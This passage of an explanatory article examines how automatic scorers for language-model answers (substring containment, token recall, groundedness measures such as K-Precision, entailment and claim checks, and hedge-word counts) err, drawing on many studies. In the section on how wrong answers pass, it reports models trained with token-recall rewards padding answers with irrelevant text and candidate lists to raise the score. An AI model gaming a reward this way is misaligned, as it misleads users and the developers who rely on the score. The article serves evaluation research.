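| Alpaca | 8.8 | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
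| Llama-2 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

Of the five models, Llama-2 came last by exact match, at 0.6%, and first by token recall. The exact-match score is clearly misleading, since a system that answers questions properly should not score so low. But that doesn't prove that Llama-2 was the best. Extra words can never lower token recall, so the measure favours models that write more, and Llama-2's very low F1 suggests that it wrote the longest answers. Nobody labelled the full set of answers by hand, but the human grading by Kamalloo and colleagues makes such a reversal plausible, because it also moved a chat-style model from near the bottom to the top.

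The experiment also provides little evidence about false passes, because Adlakha and colleagues studied the correct answers that F1 rejected but not the wrong answers that token recall accepted. They warn that recall might give a statement and its negation the same score, but expect this to be rare because models "tend to answer in affirmation rather than negation".

### How often containment is wrong

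In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of error. They collected answers from five systems to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, and judged every answer themselves. Answers from the four chat-style models passed the automatic check if they contained any listed reference answer. The fifth system, FiD, was scored by exact match.

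| Model (Natural Questions) | Contains a reference | Correct by human judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7% | 65.5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57.9% | 73.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 61.8% | 78.8% |
| Bing Chat | 65.4% | 79.9% |

Containment passed few wrong answers but failed many correct ones. For these four models, at least 96% of the answers that passed were correct, but only 76% to 80% of the correct answers passed. Across all five systems, 1.1% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong but passed (about 4% of all wrong answers), and 14.7% were correct but failed (about 20% of all correct answers). On TriviaQA, containment understated the chat models' accuracy by only 7 to 8 points.

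*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) calls a score of this kind "an upper bound on programmatic match". For these models, true accuracy was well above the score, so the score is not an upper bound on accuracy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no automatic scorer reproduced the human ranking of the systems. But in their accuracy figures, containment ranked the four chat models in the same order as the human judges on both tests. When FiD is included, the only difference is on Natural Questions, where it swaps places with the older ChatGPT, which was scored by different rules.

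They also sorted 100 of the scorer's errors for each system by cause. For the chat models, paraphrases accounted for 29% to 60% of the errors and synonyms for 12% to 37%. Much of the rest came from partial names and from dates written in another order. Only 5% or 6% were wrong answers that included the reference.

In some languages, string matching can also reject correct answers because words change form. In Russian, for example, a noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence, so a correct country name may not match the form in the reference. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) found such failures, along with names that the model had transliterated into Cyrillic differently from the reference.

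Substring match makes fewer mistakes when the model answers briefly. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) reports a manual check of 200 answers in which substring match was right every time. The models had followed an instruction to give short, exact answers, and their wrong answers tended to name a completely different person or place. Finding no errors in 200 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. With answers this short, though, exact match would probably have done nearly as well.

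### How wrong answers pass

The program normalises the answer "9 am, not 11 am" to "9 am not 11 am" and searches it for "11 am". It finds the string at the end and returns a pass, regardless of the "not" before it.

A developer could add a rule that rejects a match if "not" comes just before the reference string. That would catch this answer, but not "11 am is wrong, it opens at 9 am". It would also miss Answer C, which has no negation and passes because it contains "11 am", although it gives that as the weekday time. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an invented answer to the question of who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. The answer names F. Scott Fitzgerald only as a friend of Ernest Hemingway, and then discusses a book by Hemingway.

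*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) estimates how often a correct name comes with a wrong claim. It counts the correct names in models' answers and has an LLM judge check whether each answer states the relation in question. The judge confirmed the relation for about 98% of these names on one type of question, but for 94% on questions about a term's place in a hierarchy. When the relation was wrong, the model named a correct ancestor of the term but placed the term at the wrong point in the hierarchy. The paper acknowledges that these figures depend on the judge's errors.

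Very short references can match by accident even when the program checks for whole words. One question in *Injecting Falsehoods* asks where in England Judi Dench was born, and the reference is "York", so the answer "New York" would pass. If the reference is "no", a whole-word matcher would accept "There is no doubt that it does".

A model can also pass by listing several candidates. "It opens at 9 am, 10 am or 11 am" contains the reference, and so would a list of every hour of the day. As with token recall, adding text never turns a pass into a fail. This may not matter much if nobody has trained the model to exploit it, but it matters a lot if the score is a training reward.

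Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, used token recall to reward a model that answers questions by searching. The model learned to add a great deal of irrelevant information to its answers. They then subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = token recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)), 0), 4)

The penalty is zero until the answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. If the reference is "11 am", a model can list eight different times of day (16 words) without a penalty. Wu and colleagues observed the model listing candidate answers within this limit.

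Finally, they used an LLM judge as the reward, which raised the score by 34.7 points over plain token recall and by 19.5 over the version with the penalty. The gain is probably overstated because the judge that measured it was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, like the one that supplied the reward. Their main results table still uses token recall.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) describes a model that also wrote overlong answers to raise the chance of including the right one. The researchers switched the reward to F1, which penalises extra words. The paper calls the original reward "exact match", but exact match gives no reward to an answer with extra words, so the original was probably some form of containment check.

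Developers can check for listing directly. *QO-Bench* (2026), a test in which many answers are lists, scores only recall, but it separately counts how often a system's list is more than twice as long as the correct one. For most of its systems, short or empty lists were more common than overlong ones. A model answering without any documents gave overlong lists on 9.9% of questions but had a recall of only 0.6%, so the long lists had not helped it.

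### Containment in a preregistered study

The design of a test can make false passes much more common. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studies what chatbots do when a user questions their answer. In some conversations, the user's second message states the correct answer. A model that disagrees may repeat the user's suggestion while rejecting it, and a containment check then counts its reply as a corrected error.

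Tran preregistered the scorer by fixing it in writing before generating the answers. An answer passed if it matched an alias exactly, or if either contained the other as whole words. The paper illustrates the known weakness with the answer "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which passes if the reference is Edward Hopper.

To check whether answers containing the right string also endorsed it, Tran screened most models' answers with a regular expression for negations. Mistral 7B tended to put the user's suggestion inside a longer sentence, so Tran had a language model read its answers in full. On 200 trivia questions, scoring by containment gave 49 cases in which Mistral went from wrong to right after the user supplied the answer. Removing replies that did not endorse the answer left 39.

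The difference was larger in a later experiment on 139 errors that Mistral had repeated when the user asked again. When the user plainly stated the correct answer, containment scored 72% of the errors as repaired and the full reading scored 55%. When the message presented the answer as a retrieved note, the figures were 71% and 25%. If the full reading is right, about two thirds of the passes in the second case were false, compared with at most 4% for Wang and colleagues' chat models. A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will be accurate on a test that puts the reference answer into the conversation.

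Tran also scored the later experiments with an LLM judge, after setting an accuracy standard for it. The judge missed that standard, so containment remained the main scorer, and the paper reports the judge's results and the full readings beside it. This seems right, because switching to a judge that had failed its test would have given up the protection of preregistration without a good reason to expect better labels. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) similarly reports containment alongside exact match but no judge scores. Its judge had marked between 11% and 65% of abstentions as correct, depending on the system, and when it scored the same 50 outputs 20 times, the accuracy ranged from 30% to 38%.

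Keeping containment did affect one of Tran's conclusions. Tran planned to treat a message that did not supply an answer as able to repair errors if it repaired at least 15% of them. For one such message to Llama 3 8B, there were 15 repairs out of 160 (9.4%) under containment and 24 (exactly 15%) under labels based on the judge and the full readings. But by those same labels, nine of the 24 answers had been correct from the start and were wrongly marked incorrect under containment. When Tran also used the new labels to decide which answers had originally been wrong, the rate was 15 out of 149 (10.1%).

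## How is groundedness scored, and what does the score leave out?

A groundedness scorer compares the model's answer with the source text, so it works without reference answers. A company can use one to monitor a chatbot that answers customers from its help pages. This comparison is harder than matching a reference answer, which is often two or three words long, because a source text can run to many pages and the scorer has to find the few words that bear on each statement. Developers mainly use four methods: counting shared words, comparing embeddings, running an entailment model, and checking the answer one claim at a time.

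### Shared words and similar meanings

K-Precision is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the source text:

K-Precision = answer tokens found in the source / all tokens in the answer

Adlakha and colleagues proposed K-Precision in the same study that recommended token recall for correctness. The K stands for "knowledge", their word for the source text. Researchers had previously used K-F1, which also counts how much of the source appears in the answer. That makes little sense for a narrow question, because a good answer leaves out most of the source. Against the 13-token museum passage, "11 am" has a K-Precision of 2/2 but a K-F1 of only 0.27.

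Answer B ("On Sundays the museum opens at 11 am, two hours later than on weekdays") scores 9/13, or 0.69, because the tokens "two", "hours", "later" and "than" are not in the source. Answer C, which swaps the two times, scores 13/13 because it only reorders the source's tokens. Any threshold low enough to pass B therefore also passes C. Answer D scores 7/13, but one of the seven matches is accidental, since the "am" in "I am not certain" matches an "am" in the opening times.

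Embedding similarity uses the same kind of vectors as BERTScore, but usually only one for the whole answer (a) and one for the whole source (s):

similarity = cos(a, s) = (a · s) / (|a| × |s|)

If there are several source documents, the scorer can keep the highest similarity, as Sinha does in *The Semantic Illusion* (2025). Paraphrasing lowers the score only slightly. But one vector for a whole text mostly reflects its topic, and C has the same topic and words as the passage, so it should score close to 1. Sinha found that similarity scorers often fail to distinguish false answers from supported ones.

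### Entailment models

An entailment model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, the probability that the premise contradicts it, and the probability that neither holds. To score groundedness, the developer uses the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis:

groundedness = P(entailment | premise = source, hypothesis = answer)

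A bare answer such as "11 am" is not a statement, so no source can imply it. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) deals with this by adding the question to the premise.

Longer answers need one more step, because some sentences may have support while others have none. The scorer compares each sentence with each passage of the source and keeps the highest probability for that sentence. It then combines the sentences in one of two ways:

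mean version = average over sentences of the highest P(entailment) from any passage

minimum version = lowest, over sentences, of the highest P(entailment) from any passage

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, nine with a probability of 0.95 and one invented sentence with a probability of 0.05. The mean version gives 0.86, which would pass most thresholds, and the minimum version gives 0.05. The minimum version catches the invention, but it can also fail a good answer because of a single mistake by the entailment model. *HalluScan* (2026) uses the mean version with extracted claims instead of sentences.

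Long sources are hard to score because many entailment models accept only a few hundred words. Faujdar and Kadvani measured the effect on 2,000 summaries, about half of which contained errors that ChatGPT had written on request. Their model received only the first 800 characters of each document, while the median document had 3,458. Its AUROC was 0.567, where 0.5 is guessing. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised the AUROC to 0.629, but doubling the limit again lowered the AUROC to 0.577 because the input then exceeded the model's configured length.

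They then split each document into passages and compared every sentence with every passage, which took about twenty times as many comparisons. The mean version reached 0.683 and the minimum version 0.633. A developer who sees a poor result from an entailment model should therefore first check how much of the source the model received.

Splitting the source into passages can also make the scorer reject a true statement that the full source supports. Answer B's claim of "two hours later" depends on both opening times. If the weekday time is in one passage and the Sunday time in another, neither passage alone supports the claim.

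### Checking one claim at a time

The fourth method has two well-known versions, FActScore (2023) and RAGAS (2024). FActScore checks a long text against evidence that it retrieves, while RAGAS checks an answer against the documents the model received. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, describe how RAGAS works. A language model first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. It then decides, for each claim, whether the documents support it. The score is a simple fraction:

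groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Answer C contains two claims:

1. The museum opens at 9 am on Sundays.
2. The museum opens at 11 am on weekdays.

Answer C should score 0/2 because the passage contradicts both of its claims. Answer B should score 2/2 if the language model does the subtraction, or 1/2 if it marks the two-hour difference as unsupported because the passage doesn't state it outright. The table gives the scores expected if the model extracts and checks every claim correctly.

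| Answer | Grounded? | K-Precision | K-F1 | Supported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ("11 am") | yes | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1/1 |
| B (true, wordy) | yes | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2/2 |
| C (times swapped) | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0/2 |
| D (hedged) | yes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1/1 |
| "9 am" | no | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0/1 |

K-Precision gives full marks to both false answers and its two lowest scores to true ones. The claim check gets all five right, but only if the extraction step keeps each time with its day. Otherwise, it might split Answer C into four claims: that the museum opens at 9 am, at 11 am, on Sundays, and on weekdays. The passage supports all four, so C would score 4/4. The extraction step also has to drop "I am not certain" from Answer D, since a passage about the museum can't support a remark about the model's confidence.

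Some scorers combine the last two methods. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026), in *Deepchecks*, describe one that their company sells. A small language model extracts the factual statements, a search finds the most relevant passages for each, and each statement gets an entailment score. Searching first avoids the length limit, but a failed search can make a supported statement look unsupported.

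### Agreement with human raters

Adlakha and colleagues tested groundedness scorers in 2023 on answers from the same four models they had used for correctness. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three tests and received the passage that contained the answer. Graders marked each answer as fully, partially or not at all supported. The researchers then removed cases where the passage turned out to be irrelevant, which left 544 labelled answers, 85% of them fully supported.

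K-Precision had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the human labels, compared with 0.55 for a GPT-4 judge. The gap was wider on Kendall's τ, another measure of rank correlation (0.43 and 0.55). K-Precision did much better than a GPT-3.5 judge, which reached 0.24.

*On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) repeats much of this comparison on harder material. Language models turned documents of 2 to 50 pages into podcast scripts, and ten people rated 328 of the speakers' turns. The table shows the scorers that appear in both studies. FaithCritic is a model trained to detect unsupported statements in dialogue.

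| Scorer | Answers to questions, Adlakha and colleagues (Spearman) | Podcast turns, Dutta and colleagues (Pearson) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K-F1 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| FaithCritic | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-4o as a judge | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The two studies use different correlation measures, so the columns are only roughly comparable. In both, an LLM judge had the highest correlation, followed by counting words and then the more elaborate similarity measures. The judge was also more consistent in the podcast study, where its correlation stayed between 0.59 and 0.68 across five kinds of document, while K-Precision's ranged from 0.24 on financial reports to 0.54 on policy documents.

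K-Precision probably did well in 2023 because most unsupported answers brought in new words. It works much less well on answers that follow the passage closely but change a detail, as Adlakha and colleagues found partially supported answers tended to do. In one of their examples, the passage says that dragonflies cruise at about 9.9 miles per hour, and GPT-3.5 wrote "about 10-15 miles per hour" in an answer that otherwise took nearly every word from the passage.

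The measure can also distort comparisons between models. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5 averaged 94% K-Precision, while the other three models averaged between 65% and 70%. Adlakha and colleagues take this as a sign that the more conversational models are less faithful to their sources. That may be partly true, but Flan-T5 also answers in short phrases close to the source's wording, as its high exact-match score suggests. The others write full sentences in their own words and lose points for this, as Answer B does.

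Tests on legal answers show how much the choice of scoring method can matter. In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o introduce small deviations from the source into answers that legal professionals had approved. They then tested 14 scorers on 316 answers. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers. Guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5.

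| Method | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Embedding similarity | 0.49 |
| Three ready-made consistency models | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one question about the whole answer | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, one question about the whole answer | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, claim by claim | 0.77 |

Checking claim by claim improved Claude's result by six points over asking it a single question. But it barely beat GPT-4o with a single question, and on the development set it took 26 seconds per answer compared with about two. RefChecker, which also splits answers into claims, in the form of triplets of subject, relation and object, was right only about half the time with either model it used. One possible cause is the kind of extraction error described above, since a triplet such as "museum – opens at – 9 am" has no place for the day.

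A scorer that works on one kind of question may fail on another. *KoBLEX* (2025) applied a faithfulness score from Trautmann and colleagues to Korean legal questions that require several steps of reasoning, and the score's correlation with human ratings was only 0.07. Those ratings may have covered more than groundedness, since their correlation with token F1, which compares the output with a reference answer and doesn't use the source, was 0.61.

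Two studies from 2026 are more favourable to LLM judges, but both are small. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts rated 50 answers and agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.96). RAGAS scores, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, had a correlation above 0.77 with each expert's ratings. With 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.63 to 0.86.

*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared a Qwen judge with three people on 100 answers from a working system and found a rank correlation of 0.59. The judge's ratings differed from the human average by only 0.18 points on a five-point scale. However, the people gave an average of 4.78, so a program that gave every answer a 5 would have been off by only 0.22. When nearly all the answers are good, a small average error is weak evidence that the scorer can find the bad ones.

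### What happens when the source is empty

Groundedness scorers differ on whether they look for missing support or, like part of the correctness rule of Valjakka and colleagues, for contradictions. Suppose that S of an answer's claims have support in the source, C contradict it, and U are claims on which it is silent. Two scores are then possible:

support score = S / (S + C + U)

no-contradiction score = (S + U) / (S + C + U)

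If the developer deletes the source, every claim falls into U, because there is nothing to support or contradict it. The support score drops to 0 and the no-contradiction score rises to 1, even if the model claims that the museum opens at 3 am on Sundays.

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) compared five ways of searching medical literature for passages to give to GPT-4o-mini, which then answered 250 biomedical questions. As a baseline, they also had the model answer without any passages. They scored all the answers with the faithfulness measure in DeepEval, an open-source testing toolkit that extracts claims and checks them with a language model.

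| Condition | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five search methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No source | 0.978 | 0.287 |

In Bal and Puhan's study, the model without a source got the highest faithfulness score. They call this an artefact and explain that the measure checks for contradictions, which cannot occur without a source. But their methods section defines the measure as whether the context supports every claim, and by that definition the score should be near 0. Trautmann and colleagues also describe their version of the DeepEval check as a search for contradictions.

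Refusals may also have contributed. The prompt told the model to reply that the evidence was insufficient if the documents did not contain the answer, and such a reply contains no claims that could conflict with anything. But Bal and Puhan describe the answers without a source as generic biomedical text that did not address the question. The low relevancy score is consistent with either explanation.

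The same problem can be harder to notice when a source is present. If a search returns passages about the wrong disease, a model's claims about the right one will rarely contradict them, so a no-contradiction score may stay high even though the search has failed. An easy way to find out which kind of score a tool computes is to delete the source from a few dozen test items and score them again.

### High overlap with little support

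An answer's groundedness score can also disagree with its score against a reference answer. Michaels and Johnson entered a contest in which each system received a scientific question and ten documents, some of them irrelevant. They submitted answers from two pipelines that used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. The second pipeline removed irrelevant passages before Gemma answered and removed unsupported citations afterwards. They also submitted answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which received the full documents.

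The organisers compared the answers with hidden reference answers. Michaels and Johnson measured groundedness themselves, using RAGAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checker.

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Supported by the ten documents | Supported by the cited documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.553 | 0.528 |
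| Gemma, standard pipeline | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Gemma, with filtering | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.784 | 0.758 |

The two systems with the best overlap scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude, gave the answers with the least support in the documents. Yet 90% of GPT-5.5's citations and all of Claude's matched the organisers' list of relevant documents. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two large models identified the relevant documents but answered mainly from what they had learned in training. If so, their higher overlap with the reference answers came from training data and not from the retrieved text.

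This is an inference, although the researchers also read some of GPT-5.5's answers themselves. The sample had 47 questions, and nobody compared the checker's verdicts with human labels. The prompt asked for a synthesis of several passages, and a checker may miss the support for a claim that combines them. The difference between the large models and Gemma is probably too big for such misses to explain all of it. That argument doesn't apply to the filtering step, which brought no statistically significant improvement in support from the cited documents.

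The organisers also published nugget coverage scores, where a nugget usually means a key fact that a good answer should contain. Claude scored 0.443, GPT-5.5 0.308, standard Gemma 0.210 and filtered Gemma 0.152. This order is the reverse of their ranking by support in the ten documents. The filtered pipeline declined to answer when it found no evidence, which helps a groundedness score but lowers coverage.

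### Why saying little scores well

Dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of claims in an answer gives a kind of precision. This score depends only on what the answer states, so it includes no penalty for omissions.

Suppose a model could state five relevant facts, and the chances that the source supports its version of each are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. If it states all five, its expected score is their average, 0.87. If it states only the first, its expected score is 0.99. Adding a claim lowers the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is below the average for the claims already in the answer. A model therefore gets the highest expected score by stating only its safest fact, even though the longer answer would give the reader more than four correct facts on average.

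An answer with no claims gives 0/0, so the programmer has to decide how to count it. Counting a refusal as 1 gives a perfect score to a model that refuses every question, while counting it as 0 penalizes a model for declining when it should. If refusals are left out of the average, each model is scored only on the questions it answered. This choice can affect a large share of the results. When Adlakha and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if the passage lacked the answer, Llama-2 declined between 52% and 62% of questions, depending on the test, even though the passage contained the answer.

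Coverage measures the missing half:

coverage = relevant facts that the answer states correctly / all relevant facts

If a visitor asks for the museum's opening hours on all days, the answer "It opens at 9 am on weekdays" has a groundedness of 1/1 but a coverage of 1/2. Combining the two with the F1 formula gives 0.67. To calculate coverage, however, someone has to list all the relevant facts, and for most questions no such list exists.

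### A test with a complete list of facts

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoids this problem by using Formula 1, where public timing data records every lap. A program uses the data to list facts about each strategic decision, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres, which type the team fitted and where the driver finished. The data set has 7,253 decisions from 157 races. A language model receives the data for one decision and explains it in English, Spanish or Portuguese. A second language model extracts the claims from the explanation, and a program checks them against the list. Precision is the share of claims that the data supports, and coverage is the share of listed facts that the explanation states correctly.

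The main comparison uses a sample of 207 decisions from a season held out for testing. The table shows results for two of the three languages and uses the F1 of precision and coverage as the combined score.

| Model | English precision | English coverage | English combined | Portuguese precision | Portuguese coverage | Portuguese combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
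| Grok 4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

The paper's abstract highlights that Grok has the highest precision and the lowest combined score, which is true only in Portuguese. In English, Grok has the best combined score of the six models. The Portuguese result is also fragile, because Grok leads GPT-5.5 on precision by 0.001 and trails Gemini on the combined score by 0.009.

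Claude's results are better evidence for the paper's argument. In Portuguese, it has the lowest precision but the highest combined score, by 0.18. It made about 12 claims per answer, compared with about four for Grok. The same reversal occurs in Spanish, where Claude's precision is 0.801 and its combined score is 0.817, though its lead over Grok is small.

A content filter on the platform that hosted Grok and DeepSeek blocked 71 of the 207 English items, and Santillana excluded these items from the scores of those two models but not the others. Grok therefore ranked first in English on a smaller set of questions, which may have been easier or harder than the full set. The filter removed only three items in Spanish and Portuguese.

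Santillana tested in English whether the models left facts out because nobody had asked for them. When told to state every fact that the data supported, five of the models averaged 0.47 coverage, down from 0.60. Coverage rose for Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini but fell for the other three, and Grok's dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that poor prompting does not explain the low coverage.

Oddly, asking for every fact produced a third as many facts. Elsewhere in the paper, Santillana reports that when claim extraction failed, the software recorded zero coverage without a warning, which reversed a ranking until the author rescored the answers. Such a fault could produce a drop like Grok's. At most, the test shows that one prompt did not help.

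In a second experiment, the models wrote forecasts from 150 United States weather records in each language, using data on temperature, wind, rain and sky. Grok was the most precise model in all three languages but never had the best combined score. DeepSeek was the least precise in all three, yet it had the best combined score in English and Spanish. In Portuguese, it came last on both precision and the combined score. The most precise model is often not the most complete, but high precision does not reliably go with low coverage.

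Santillana, the sole author, used no human raters, so the evidence that the scorer works comes from other programs. The systems ranked the same when a different language model extracted the claims, and the automatic score correlated at 0.55 with GPT-5.5's judgments of 120 explanations. A template that stated only true facts scored 1.0, and one with deliberate errors scored 0.59.

The list of facts is also complete only for the kinds of fact the program looks for. In one case, the data recorded that a driver was protecting a teammate but did not include the teammate's name. A model's explanation included the name Verstappen and a claim that the move had influenced the championship. Neither was in the data, but the scorer had no category for such claims, so it never extracted them and gave the explanation a perfect precision score.

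Coverage can also be gamed. Santillana trained several small models on template texts that state the listed facts, and they reached combined scores of about 0.98, well above every large model in the table. Santillana acknowledges that the small models may mostly have learned to imitate the templates. A high coverage score shows that an answer contains the listed facts, which is useful only if those are the facts the reader needs. For the question about Sundays, the reader needs only one opening time, so adding the weekday hours doesn't improve the answer.

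## Can counting hedge words measure how certain an answer is?

Answer D gives the right opening time but expresses doubt about it. A hedge scorer is meant to detect such doubt from vocabulary alone, so it needs neither a reference answer nor a source text. The developer writes a list of hedges, and often a second list of confidence words such as "clearly". A matching rule determines what counts as an occurrence, and the program returns a count or a rate per 100 words. Some developers add a threshold, such as labelling every answer with at least one hedge as uncertain.

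A rate can understate the doubt in a long answer. D has one "may" in 14 words, or 7.1 per 100. If the same sentence opened a 200-word description of the museum with no other "may", the rate would fall to 0.5 per 100, but the doubt about the opening time would be the same.

### Two published word lists

Two studies from 2026 print their lists in full. In the first, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked models to judge personal disputes that they had retold in different ways. They measured how assured the models' explanations sounded:

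net stance = 100 × (confidence words − hedges) / all words

In the second study, *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions. They then challenged each correct answer with an argument for a wrong option, and compared the wording of the answers the models kept with that of the answers they abandoned.

| | van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Nikeghbal and colleagues |
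| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching rule | whole words, plus any word starting with "seem" or "appear" | any matching string of letters |
| Negation | ignores a match if "not", "never" or similar is among the three words before it | no check |
| "but", "while", "however" | not on the list | hedges |
| "may", "might", "perhaps" | hedges | hedges |
| "probably", "likely", "seems" | hedges | not on the list |

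Substring matching with the second list wrongly finds the hedges "but" in "button", "may" in "mayor" and "while" in "meanwhile". It also finds the confidence words "thus" in "enthusiasm" and "is right" in "his right hand". Even as whole words, "but" and "while" often express contrast without any doubt, as in "It opens at 9 am on weekdays but at 11 am on Sundays". The list also misses the hedge in "It is probably 11 am". Nikeghbal and colleagues describe their lists as lightweight proxies that are not exhaustive.

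The first list avoids most of these errors, but it still counts "may" when the word gives permission, as in "Visitors may take photographs". It also counts the month in "The museum closes in May", because it ignores capitalisation. It misses "I think" and "roughly". The negation rule can also remove a real hedge. In "It is not open but may open at 11 am", the program ignores "may" because "not" is the third word before it.

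Van Nuenen and Sachdeva checked some of their choices by reading examples. They considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, but in 200 random occurrences they found none that expressed doubt. Most were plain judgements, such as "Your reaction is reasonable".

The differences in their results can also be small. The largest average change in net stance, after retelling a dispute in the third person, was +0.082, which is about one extra confidence word, or one hedge fewer, in 1,200 words. A large sample can reveal this change, but few readers would notice it in a single paragraph. Such a small change is weak support for the paper's conclusion that how a user tells a story affects how authoritatively the model gives its advice.

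A third list comes from *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026), a study of interviews. It includes "certain" as a certainty word but, as printed, omits "may" from its hedges. The table applies all three lists to the museum answers and two short extra ones.

| Answer | True? | Hedges, van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Hedges, Nikeghbal and colleagues | Hedges, Chen | Certainty words, Chen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
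| A ("11 am") | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (true, wordy) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (times swapped) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (hedged) | yes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Probably 11 am" | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I think it's 11 am" | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

D has one hedge ("may") on the first list, two ("may" and "but") on the second, and none on the third. Chen's list counts "not certain" as a sign of certainty, which makes D look more confident than the false answer C. The negation rule of van Nuenen and Sachdeva would prevent that mistake by discarding the match, but it would not count "not certain" as doubt, although this is the clearest expression of doubt in the sentence. Their study excluded texts of fewer than 20 words, so it would have left out all six answers.

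### Certainty words in interviews

Chen's study tests keyword lists on people rather than language models. It covers 85 interviews with the investors Ray Dalio and Cathie Wood, the economist Kenneth Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan. Chen first counted negative words ("crisis", "debt") and certainty words ("absolutely", "never") in each month's interviews. The two counts rose and fell together for all four speakers, which suggested that they sounded most certain when they were most pessimistic.

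Chen then had a language model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, label all 32,625 sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. The table shows the correlation between negativity and certainty across months under each method.

| Speaker | Months | Keywords | Language model's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalio | 21 | 0.851 | 0.206 |
| Wood | 14 | 0.725 | −0.514 |
| Rogoff | 10 | 0.917 | 0.063 |
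| Zeihan | 12 | 0.932 | −0.223 |

None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant. Two established word lists gave results similar to Chen's own. Chen concludes that the original pattern came from counting words without regard to context.

However, part of the fall probably has a simpler cause. The printed formula for the monthly keyword score is:

monthly score = 30,000 × matches × number of interviews / total characters

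Dividing the matches by the total characters adjusts for the amount of speech, but multiplying by the number of interviews undoes that adjustment. If a speaker uses words at the same rate in a month with one interview and a month with five, every keyword score is five times higher in the second month. Scores for negative words and certainty words would therefore rise together whatever the speaker said. This would also explain why hedges correlated with negative words almost as strongly as certainty words did, at 0.80 to 0.88. The language model's results are shares of sentences, so they don't have this problem.

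The sentence-level check is better evidence against keyword counting because it doesn't use the monthly formula. The keyword list had flagged 547 of Dalio's sentences as highly certain. The language model labelled 135 of these as hedged and 88 as neutral, a total of 223 (41%). In one, Dalio described being "never absolutely totally confident", where the list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. Another was counted because it contained "a certain body", where "certain" means "particular". The list also didn't account for softening words, as in "sort of clear" and "almost everything".

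The 41% figure is how often the two programs disagreed. It is not a measured error rate, because no person labelled the sentences. The prompt also included an instruction to choose "neutral" in uncertain cases, which probably moved some sentences out of the emphatic group.

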